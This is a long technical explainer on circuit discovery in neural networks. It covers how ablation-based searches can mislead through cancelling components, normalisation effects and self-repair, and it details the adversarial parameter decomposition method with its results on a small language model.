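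This seems to contradict earlier results, in which trained masks easily beat attribution, probably partly because the benchmark gives so little weight to small circuits. Sizes below 1% of the connections make up only a hundredth of the range from 0 to 1, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing below that size and were perfect above it would have a CMD of about 0.01, better than almost every score in the table. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of the smallest circuits, which maximal ablation is meant to find. Edge Pruning's circuits in CodeLlama-13B, for example, kept less than 0.04% of the connections.

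Later entries combined the two approaches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported on eight new methods from three teams. One team used attribution scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, then averaged the result with three kinds of attribution. The average had the best CPR on all three combinations the team entered. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients on the inputs, but its CMD was 0.03, no better than before.

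Another team did well on CMD without training masks. It repeatedly resampled the data and dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. This method's CMD was 0.01 for IOI in Qwen, but 0.45 for the colour questions in Llama, worse than plain attribution's 0.09.

### From known circuits to language models

Exact patching did worse than random on the known circuit, but it had the best score in the table on the same task in GPT-2 small. Anyone who had used the known circuit to choose a method for GPT-2 small would therefore have rejected exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

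The ranking of masks and ACDC also differs between tests. ACDC was at least as good as masks on InterpBench, but Edge Pruning, a mask method, found much more faithful circuits than ACDC for varied IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. This comparison is rougher because the two tests used different mask methods.

Gupta and colleagues see InterpBench as a worst-case test. They think a method that can't find the circuit in such a small model won't give faithful circuits in a large one. The tiny gradients are a reason to doubt this, because a method could fail on InterpBench due to a problem that doesn't arise elsewhere.

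Success on these models is hard to transfer to language models for a different reason. Each InterpBench model does one task, and its circuit has its own heads and MLP blocks. The toy models for SPD share neurons between features, but the features appear independently and all undergo the same simple computation. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, and it can have several circuits that work equally well. GPT-2 small has backup heads for IOI, a kind of redundancy that the later InterpBench models were trained not to have.

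## Does an unchanged output show that the ablated parts were unused?

An unchanged output does not show that the ablated parts were unused. The four-unit network from the first section is a counterexample. Its units contribute 3, 2, −2 and 0, and maximal ablation keeps only the first. Removing either the second or the third unit alone changes the output, and maximal ablation removes both only because their contributions cancel.

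Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter definition: components are unneeded only if removing any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. If two components can be removed together but not separately, both count as important. With unit 1 kept, there are eight ways to switch the other three units on or off. The output is 3 in four of these cases, 5 in two and 1 in two. Maximal ablation tests only the case with all three units off.

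Cancelling parts also let a mask produce outputs that the full network never gives. The same four units can add up to −2, 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5, depending on which ones we keep. Someone who wanted a circuit for 5 could get one by dropping unit 3.

### A replication of the weight-sparse circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for this kind of failure in the method of Gao and colleagues, who had pruned weight-sparse transformers down to circuits small enough to read. Drori trained four two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense. In the other three, 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 of the weights were nonzero. The three tasks used ordinary English instead of Python:

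| Task | Example prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| matching a pronoun to a name | "when mia was at the park," | "she" |
| simplified IOI | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" |
| ending a sentence | "why do you want that key" | a question mark |

The main result of the original study mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The comparison is rough because the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

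The circuits also looked sensible. In the IOI circuit, for example, an attention head attends mainly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. One of its outputs is positive if that name is female and negative if it is male, and a positive value lowers the logit of "him". Drori then compared the circuits with the full models and found four problems.

**Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A sensible model of English would not do this, but a circuit of about 30 nodes got the loss below 0.05, which means a probability of about 95% for the "right" word. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few. Masks could also make Zhang's image classifier label pizzas as "alligators", which is the same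 problem on a larger scale.

One reader of the post objected that if you search through enough scrap metal, you will eventually find a usable screw, and that this doesn't make screws uninformative. That's true, but a circuit search is supposed to show whether training put the circuit in the model. If the search also finds circuits that training didn't put there, finding one isn't good evidence that training produced it.

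**An important attention pattern disappeared.** The pronoun circuit uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has none of the head's query or key nodes, so every token gets the same attention score and the head averages over the prompt. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average contains little except the name. Someone who read only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, but finding it is a large part of what the head does.

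**Some nodes changed roles.** Drori gives three examples:

- One node in the first layer is negative for female names in the pruned model. In the full model it is positive for male names.
- One attention output in the second layer depends on the gender of the first name in the pruned model, and the circuit uses it to choose between "him" and "her". In the full model, its value at the last token doesn't depend on the first name at all.
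- One MLP output tells questions from statements in the pruned model. In the full model, its value at the end of a sentence doesn't predict which of the two the sentence is.

The first example is the mildest because the node's activation is higher for male names than for female ones in both models, and a later layer might need only the difference. The other two are much more serious because a researcher would describe these nodes by what they do in the circuit, and that description would be wrong for the model.

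**Circuits generalised differently from the model.** Drori pruned for the IOI task using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can always get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the correct rule, or the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, which is a shortcut. The two rules disagree only when both names have the same gender. The full model (the one with 1 in 200 weights nonzero) was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, compared with 89% of opposite-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

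Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits from these runs gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they used only the shortcut. Comparing the circuit with the model's outputs instead of the correct labels wouldn't have helped, because both rules mostly give the same answers as the model on the training prompts. Adding same-gender prompts would have helped, but a researcher has to think of the shortcut before knowing to add them.

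Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and makes no claim about whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. I think this is right, although some of the damage may come from Drori's change to the method. Gao and colleagues replaced ablated nodes with their means, while Drori used zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori now suspects that means might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

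One commenter on the post, apparently a member of the original team, was surprised by this because the team's experiments had generally found that ablating to zero gave larger circuits. The commenter found the evidence on changed nodes and attention patterns very clear. Another commenter, who researches parameter decomposition, had seen similar things in that work. This researcher suspects that in a very large network, a search can get almost any result with few nodes by ablating important nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way.

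Measuring the problem is harder than finding examples of it. Drori ablated each node of the full model separately, ranked the nodes by how much the loss rose, and counted how many of the top 20 were in each circuit. Every circuit scored badly on this test. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep later activations in their usual range, much as a constant would. It isn't obvious that an explanation of pronouns should include them.

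### How normalisation amplifies what remains

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which divide the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size, called the scale. This keeps activations from growing or shrinking too much between layers. The usual version is LayerNorm, and a simpler one, RMSNorm, divides a list z of d numbers by

σ(z) = √((z₁² + … + z_d²) / d).

Ablation usually makes the stream smaller, so the normalization layer divides by less and whatever remains gets larger. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.2 in the direction that raises the right answer, for a total of 2, and everything else in the stream has a size of 10. The stream's length is √(2² + 10²) = 10.2, so after division the useful direction has 2/10.2, or 0.196. If we ablate nine of the ten nodes and most of everything else, leaving 0.2 in the useful direction and 1 elsewhere, the length falls to 1.02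 and the result is 0.2/1.02, again 0.196. The remaining node now has the same effect as all ten had before, so the search marks the other nine as unneeded.

Drori found that the stream entering the last normalisation layer was indeed smaller in the pruned models. One can remove the effect by freezing the scales: running the full model first, saving the number each normalisation layer divides by, and using these numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the single node would then contribute 0.2/10.2, or about 0.02. As expected, freezing led to much larger circuits at the same loss.

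But freezing the scales didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. When Drori froze them, the circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. Drori tuned the search settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. Still, normalisation can't be the only problem, because cancellation doesn't depend on it.

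Zhang measured the amplification in image classifiers. When Zhang froze the scales, circuits trained on labels lost 22.6 points of accuracy in the dense model and 11.3 points in a model with 90% of its weights already pruned. This matters when comparing models, because the pruned model's circuits looked smaller than the dense model's without a correction and slightly larger with one, although the uncertainty was large in both cases.

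Freezing also made training unstable. Mean replacement can make the stream at some positions much larger than it was in the full model, and dividing it by the old, smaller scale then produces numbers too large for the computer to store. Nine of Zhang's circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang instead divides by the larger of the full model's scale and the current one, which blocks amplification without causing overflow. The circuit then depends on the full model for its scales, so it can no longer run alone.

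### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two definitions of "unneeded". After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Most prompts activate hundreds of the model's subcomponents, so the researchers searched for a smaller set that was enough for this one prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and let only the causal importances change.

They ran the search in two ways. In the first, each mask was equal to the subcomponent's causal importance, so everything outside the kept set was off, as in maximal ablation. In the second, the prediction also had to hold under random masks and under masks that an adversary chose to do as much damage as possible. The table shows the probability of "her" for both kept sets under all three kinds of mask.

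| Search | Subcomponents kept | Masks equal to importance | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| with adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents easily pass the usual test, because they predict "her" with more confidence than the full model. But restoring the right combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents almost eliminates the prediction. Random masks don't reveal this. A third search, which used random masks but no adversary, kept 14 subcomponents, and their probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose the masks. Even the 150 are incomplete, since their probability of 0.443 is below the full model's 0.586.

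The search that found six subcomponents used a penalty of 1.0 on causal importance, while the search that found 150 used 0.09, so some of the difference in size probably comes from the penalty instead of the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how many subcomponents the first search would have kept with the weaker penalty. This doesn't affect the main finding that the six fail badly under attack.

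In a second case, the penalties were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The ordinary search kept 14 subcomponents and the adversarial one kept 158, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar symbols. The 14 also predicted the bracket correctly at first, but failed completely when the adversary chose the masks.

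In the bracket case, Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the group of subcomponents that write the output of the second attention layer at "v". Removing the group from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same group from the set of 158. With everything else outside the set switched off, the probability stayed at about 1.000. With adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model. Ordinary masking therefore made the group look unused, although the test in the full model had shown that it matters.

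### Why a kept set can beat the full model

Six subcomponents predict "her" better than the whole model does because a language model also computes support for other continuations, and the search can remove that support. Bushnaq and colleagues think the six don't include the parts that suppress competing answers. Those parts aren't needed when the parts that support competing answers are ablated too.

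In a made-up example with two possible answers, "her" and "the", some components add 3 to the logit of "her", others add 6 to the logit of "the", and a third group subtracts 3.35 from the logit of "the". The table gives the probability of "her" for three choices of which components to keep.

| Components running | Logit of "her" | Logit of "the" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of them | 3 | 2.65 | 0.59 |
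| only those for "her" | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| all except those that hold "the" back | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |

Maximal ablation returns the second row, a small set that outperforms the full model. The adversary finds the third row by keeping the support for "the" and removing what counteracts it. The same thing happens in the four-unit network, where the values 2 and −2 cancel exactly. Here the values are 6 and −3.35, which leaves 2.65 of support for "the" and makes the full model less confident.

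Removing competing components could also explain some of the other cases in which a circuit outperformed its full model, such as the speech circuit that recognised vowels far better than the whole network. Another possible explanation is that the masks learned new rules, which can happen when they are trained on correct labels.

Bushnaq and colleagues treat these high scores as further evidence that the small sets are unfaithful. But the set of 150 scored even higher, at 1.000, when everything outside it was off. Both searches minimised the loss on the word "her", which is 0.53 at a probability of 0.586 and keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so both favoured sets that give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. Such a set has changed the model's behaviour, but another test, such as the adversary's, is needed to tell whether it has also left out most of the computation.

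### Self-repair

Removing components one at a time would catch the cancelling units in the four-unit network, because removing any one of them alone changes the output. But suppose unit 3 outputs the negative of whatever unit 2 outputs. Removing unit 2 then also removes the −2 from unit 3, and the output stays at 3. Unit 2 looks unused, although it adds 2 to the sum whenever the full network runs.

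In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found two versions of this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that called for a fact, ablated one attention layer at a time, and measured each layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. A layer's direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer.

In some cases, after a layer was ablated, a later attention layer added more to the top answer's logit than before, as if it had taken over. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less once the layer that had raised it was gone. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier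 researchers had given as the cause of such compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the same thing happens with single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3.

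The amount of compensation varied so much from token to token that they doubted any single mechanism could explain it. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. Normalisation was one cause, because it amplifies the residual stream more when the stream is smaller. It made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they warn against taking this figure too literally. For one head they studied closely, zero ablation shrank the normalisation scale on every token they examined, and resampling did so on 91%. They therefore advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to freeze the scales.

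A small number of neurons also compensated for the missing head. They had been counteracting its effect, and did so less once it was ablated. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated depended on the prompt.

In the IOI task, three heads in GPT-2 small normally copy the right name to the output. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed all three, the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. A search that tolerates an 11% loss could therefore drop all three main heads and return a circuit built on the backups. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

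When the normalisation scales were frozen, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation was not the main cause of this repair. Holding the backups at their original outputs after the main heads were removed lowered the gap by a further 0.57, so the backups did some of the repair.

"Repair" may be the wrong word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ablation only releases an opposition that was already there, and that nothing takes over for the removed part. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They varied the core's signal along a scale λ, the dose, rather than just removing it. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite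 answer, and at 0 it is halfway between the two.

They then measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the right answer at each dose. For most of them the result was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal and γ is a fixed slope. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. In the normal model the part contributes −0.5, so it works against the right answer. With the core's signal gone it contributes 0.5, and with the signal reversed it contributes 1.5. An experimenter who compares only the first two would think that a backup had switched on, but the part has followed the same rule throughout.

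Of the 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted results at the doses in between fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a line, all with negative slopes. This fits what *Conditional Co-Ablation* found, that the backups respond more as more of the main heads are removed and already contribute something in the intact model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response here, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, perhaps because swapping one neuron's value doesn't shrink the residual stream much.

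The dose scale also shows a problem with some ordinary ablations. If a core neuron is at 10 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, the halfway value is 6, and zero ablation corresponds to a dose of −1.5. This pushes the neuron past its value for "false", so the response of the rest of the model looks larger than it would if the ablation had only removed the signal for "true".

Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task and picked parts whose outputs relate to words for true and false, so it's too early to say that all self-repair works this way. If much of it does, self-repair and cancellation are closely related. In both, one part pushes the answer up while another pushes it down, and the output changes little when an experiment removes both parts, or removes the first and thereby weakens the second.

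### What the small sets get right

Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits how much it distorts a circuit search. Rushing and Nanda point out that the search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Those few should still stand out after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

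There is also good evidence for the six subcomponents for "her". They form two pathways: four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues found that these six are almost exactly the strongest subcomponents in the two leading pathways of the larger set of 150. When the one that writes the gender information at "lost" was removed from the full model, the top prediction changed to "his". In the bracket case, removing two of the 14 subcomponents from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. So the ordinary search did find parts that the model depends on, and the resulting diagram was small enough to read.

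The same six at the same positions also predict "her" on a similar prompt, "The lady lost her crown", although the probability drops to 0.275 with random masks. If the six had worked only because of a coincidence in the first prompt, they would be less likely to work on the second.

Comparing small sets of subcomponents can also suggest new ideas about the model. For "The prince lost his crown", the search again found six subcomponents in two pathways, but the four that carry gender were less specific, responding in both male and female contexts. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts "his" by default unless something marks the person as female.

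## What changes when unneeded parts must be removable in any combination?

Maximal ablation tests a kept set in only one situation, with everything else switched off. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a stricter condition: every set of components that contains the kept set should also give the original output. Partial ablation counts too, so the condition is

f(x; m) ≈ f(x) for every mask m that is 1 on the kept set and anywhere from 0 to 1 elsewhere.

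Requiring that unneeded parts be removable in any combination can change which search result is correct. In the six-component network described earlier, component A alone preserved the output, while a greedy search got stuck with A, B, C, D and E. Under the stricter condition, the greedy search's result is the correct one. Removing any one of those five from the full network changes the output, so all five must be kept, and only F, which always outputs 0, can be removed. For the same reason, the four-unit network needs its first three units.

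The condition is also monotonic, which a greedy search needs in order to return an irreducible set. If every set containing S works and T contains S, then every set containing T works, because it also contains S. Checking the condition is hard because the components outside the kept set can be on, off or partly on in any combination.

When parts are redundant, there can still be several smallest kept sets. Suppose again that two units both output 5 and the next component takes the larger value. If we keep one unit, the other can have any mask from 0 to 1 and the maximum stays at 5. We can keep either unit, so there are two smallest kept sets.

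### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

Unlike neurons and heads, which already exist in the network, learned components can be artifacts of the method that learns them. Bushnaq and colleagues use this to construct a useless decomposition that would score perfectly under maximal ablation.

Suppose that for every text x in the training data, we invent a component that gives the network's output on x, whatever it does on other texts. We give it an importance of 1 on x and 0 everywhere else. We then add one more component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, with an importance of 0 on every text. The components now add up to the original network, and each text needs exactly one of them. But they only list texts and their outputs, which is unrelated to how the network works and gives no prediction for a new text.

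A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose its output is 2x₁ + 3x₂.

| Input | Correct output | Invented weights | Output with only those weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 7) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (−4, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | (5, 0) | 5 |

The invented weights add up to (3, 10), so the extra component is (−1, −7), which brings the total back to (2, 3). On the input (1, 1), the third component alone gives the correct 5. If we also switch on the first, which is supposedly unneeded for this input, the output becomes 14. The stricter condition therefore rules this decomposition out.

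### Combining explanations of single inputs

The condition also lets researchers combine kept sets from different inputs. If S₁ is the kept set for one text and S₂ is the kept set for another, their union contains both sets, so it must give the right output on both texts. The same holds for any number of texts, and the errors don't accumulate, because every set containing a text's kept set must stay within the same tolerance on that text.

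The lookup table doesn't allow every combination of unneeded parts to be removed. Its components for (1, 0) and (1, 1) have combined weights of (7, 7), which give outputs of 7 and 14 on those inputs instead of 2 and 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start with single texts, combine the results into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually explain a whole model. They aren't sure their current decomposition meets the condition well enough to do this.

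### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Nobody can test every mask. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2025 method, SPD, used random masks, which can estimate the average damage but may badly underestimate the worst case. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already taken), adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the masks to raise the divergence while the rest of training acts to lower it.

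As in SPD, the mask on a subcomponent with causal importance g is m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. A training step also starts as it does in SPD. A second network predicts g for every subcomponent at every position of 64 texts of 512 tokens each, and the model runs with random masks. The rest of the step involves the adversary:

1. Take the adversary's current values of r and calculate how the divergence would change with each of them. Move every r in the direction that raises the divergence, and clamp it to the range from 0 to 1.
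2. Measure the divergence with the adversary's masks.
3. Update the subcomponents and the second network to lower this divergence and the one under random masks, along with the penalties described below.

Step 1 is gradient ascent. Suppose the second network has given the four-unit network importances of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The masked output is then 3 + 2r₂ − 2r₃, and its squared error is (2r₂ − 2r₃)². If the adversary starts at r₂ = 0.5 and r₃ = 0.4, the error is 0.04 and the slopes are 0.8 and −0.8. With a step size of 0.25, r₂ rises to 0.7 and r₃ falls to 0.2, which raises the error to 1. The slopes are now 4 and −4, so the next step takes r₂ to 1 and r₃ to 0, where clamping stops them. The error is now 4, six times the average of 0.67 under random masks. Training can lower this error by raising the importance of units 2 and 3, which narrows the range of mask values the adversary can choose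 from.

The network that predicts g is an eight-layer transformer, much bigger than SPD's predictors, which each read a single number. It reads the activations entering all 24 matrices, at both earlier and later positions in the text. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also has all the hindsight that De Cao and colleagues warned about, so the masks have to rule out any kept set that works only because the predictor had access to the answer.

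The subcomponents never add up exactly to the original matrices. VPD treats the difference as an extra component, the remainder, with a causal importance fixed at 0. Unlike a subcomponent, the remainder can have a rank above one, so it could hide a complicated computation. VPD applies the random and adversarial masks to it too, so the model has to work with the remainder present, absent or partly present.

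The adversary used in training differs from the one Bushnaq and colleagues use for evaluation. In training, it has a separate r for every subcomponent at every position of every text in the batch, about 1.3 billion numbers. These values carry over to the next batch, and the adversary updates them only three times per training step. Carrying them over saves computation and should also make it hard for the adversary to fit any one text closely, because the texts change with every batch.

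However, this persistent adversary might get stuck during training and stop finding bad masks, which would make the loss look better than it should. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new adversary on each batch and give it more steps. This new adversary must use the same r for a subcomponent on every text in the batch.

### The five losses

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

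| Term | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| divergence under adversarial masks | makes unneeded subcomponents removable in the worst combinations | 0.5 |
| divergence under random masks | stops training from stalling early or neglecting ordinary combinations | 0.5 |
| total causal importance | keeps the number of needed subcomponents low | 0.0002 |
| importance weighted by frequency of use | separates unrelated computations that share a subcomponent | 0.0001 |
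| squared size of the remainder | makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights | 10,000,000 |

The last weight is so large because the term it multiplies is tiny. By the end of training, the average squared entry of the remainder was 0.0000024.

The frequency term multiplies each use of a subcomponent by log₂(1 + n), where n is its total use in the batch. If one subcomponent handles two unrelated mechanisms, each needed at four positions, it has eight uses and the term is 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4. With a separate subcomponent for each mechanism, the term is 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6. The total causal importance is 8 in both cases, so penalizing that total alone would not favor separating the mechanisms.

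Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm in terms of description length. They argue that errors in a subcomponent do more total damage if the model needs it more often, so a frequently used subcomponent must be specified more precisely, which takes a longer description. But they arrived at the formula mainly by trial and error, and they say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

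To check whether the adversary helps, they trained a second decomposition the same way but without the adversarial loss. Its loss on text was especially high when r was small and nearly all the unneeded subcomponents were therefore off, which almost never happens in random draws.

### Pruning for one prediction

To explain a single prediction, such as "her" after "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues train new causal importances for that prompt alone. These start from the values that the second network predicted, and only subcomponents with an importance above 0 are eligible. The search minimises

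−ln p("her") under random masks − ln p("her") under adversarial masks + λ Σ gᵖ,

with a weight of 0.5 on each of the first two terms. The adversary gets four steps of gradient ascent each time.

With only one prompt, the adversary can't share its choices across a batch, so it instead controls only the subcomponents that initially had some importance on that prompt, and the others get random masks. This stops it from exploiting thousands of subcomponents that the prompt hardly involves, but the search never tests the worst combinations of those subcomponents.

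This search kept 150 subcomponents for "her". For "his" after "The prince lost", it kept 160, of which 95 were also in the set for "her" at the same positions. The adversary still lowered the probability of "his" from the original model's 0.512 to 0.383.

Running only the 215 subcomponents in the union of these two sets would directly test whether explanations combine. If the stricter condition held for both sets, the model would output "her" on one prompt and "his" on the other.

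### The same test for neurons and heads

Lucius Bushnaq has suggested using an adversary in ordinary circuit searches too. The search would choose which nodes to keep, and the adversary would try to maximize the loss by choosing which of the others to ablate. The adversary would have to make the same choice for every input in a batch.

Most tests of circuits try far fewer combinations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for instance, tests its neuron circuits once with everything outside the circuit set to its mean and once with the circuit set to its mean. Gao and colleagues defended mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unnatural states should hurt a circuit much more often than it helps. That is probably true of a typical mask, but a search selects for good performance among a huge number of masks, so it can find the rare ones where the unnatural state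 helps.

According to Bushnaq, an adversary would also remove the need to freeze normalisation scales. In the earlier example with ten useful nodes, pruning could keep just one of them because it also shrank the rest of the residual stream. An adversary could restore the rest of the stream while leaving the other nine nodes off. The remaining node's contribution after normalisation would then fall from 0.196 to 0.02, so the search would have to keep more of the ten nodes.

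Unlike masks on subcomponents, this version would still need a replacement value for each ablated node.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the four-layer language model used as an example throughout, and 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents ended up in use. The decomposed model's loss on text is between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on the masks, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training computation and 2.72 after 82%.

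When other researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, the altered model performed as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations using a small number of active units, chosen here from 16 million. VPD did about as well while replacing 24 matrices at once. But GPT-4 is much larger than the model VPD was used on, and the measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

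Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have got a nearly perfect loss with all unneeded subcomponents off by training for it. They didn't include this objective in the training losses because a decomposition can score well on it without capturing the model's computation. VPD's loss of 2.94 with those subcomponents off is therefore more informative than a better score from a search that had optimised for it.

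VPD can find parts that are important at nearly every position, although it works by switching parts off. In the second attention layer, it found a pair of subcomponents that make heads attend to the previous token, one important at 96.7% of positions and the other at 99.8%. Two mechanisms needed at every position would be harder to tell apart, because the masks would never remove either one.

### Comparison with transcoders

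A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP block, trained to imitate the block's output. It has many more units than the block has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. A cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders or with VPD's subcomponents and measured how much the loss rose.

VPD did better than the transcoders at any given level of sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP block or active parameters. But the comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output and the transcoders had trained on the output of each layer. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, VPD's lead disappeared.

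Some transcoders beat VPD, but only under the conditions they were trained in. Each substitute can take as input either the original model's residual stream or one that already contains errors from earlier substitutes. The table shows how much the loss rises in both cases for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

| Method | Reading the original stream | Reading a stream with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
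| transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| transcoders trained on a stream with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that works only when earlier transcoders make their usual errors has learned to correct those errors, and that correction isn't part of the original model's computation. VPD can't learn such corrections as easily because it uses only pieces of the model's own weights, with the same nonlinear functions between them. Part of its stability also comes from its training, which masks random subsets of the matrices and so resembles both test conditions.

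Bushnaq and colleagues also compared how easy the parts are to interpret. They gave a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Once importances below 0.1 had been dropped, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

### Does VPD split mechanisms into fragments?

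When a transcoder gets more units, it often replaces one general unit with several narrow ones. This is called feature splitting, and the lookup table is its most extreme form. Requiring unneeded parts to be removable in any combination should prevent it. If a decomposition split one mechanism into a hundred specialised copies and marked only one as important on each text, the masks would also switch on many of the other copies, making the output too large and pointing it in the wrong direction.

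Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents. Each time, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once per million tokens. The figure of 9,972 came from a different counting rule. Sparsity and accuracy also hardly changed. The transcoders used nearly all their units, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

A second, direct test for fragments was to count how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one close match in a large one. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. This test is less convincing than the first because VPD's parts seldom have any close match in another run. Across random starts, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its best match was 0.28, where 1 is identical and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. The vectors that subcomponents read from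 and write to scored higher when compared separately, at 0.52 and 0.48. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained in the usual way and 0.44 when trained on the final output.

Two runs of VPD use about the same number of subcomponents, but the subcomponents differ. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than getting the same decomposition twice. That may be right, but a researcher who names a subcomponent and describes its role can't assume another run would find it.

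### What happens when the adversary gets more steps

VPD meets the stricter condition only against a fairly weak adversary. The table shows the divergence from the original model as a fresh adversary takes more gradient ascent steps on a batch of 128 texts.

| Steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At 20 steps, the model still writes text that isn't entirely nonsensical. At 160 steps, it does worse than a model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8, from any original. To reach 25 or 40, the ablated model has to give almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original.

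All of this damage comes from changing the masks on subcomponents that VPD had marked as wholly or partly unneeded, so many of those markings are wrong if the condition is taken literally. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect better adversaries in training to improve it considerably. One of their ideas is to concentrate on combinations of subcomponents that are important on other texts in the same batch, which are also the combinations that matter most for combining explanations.

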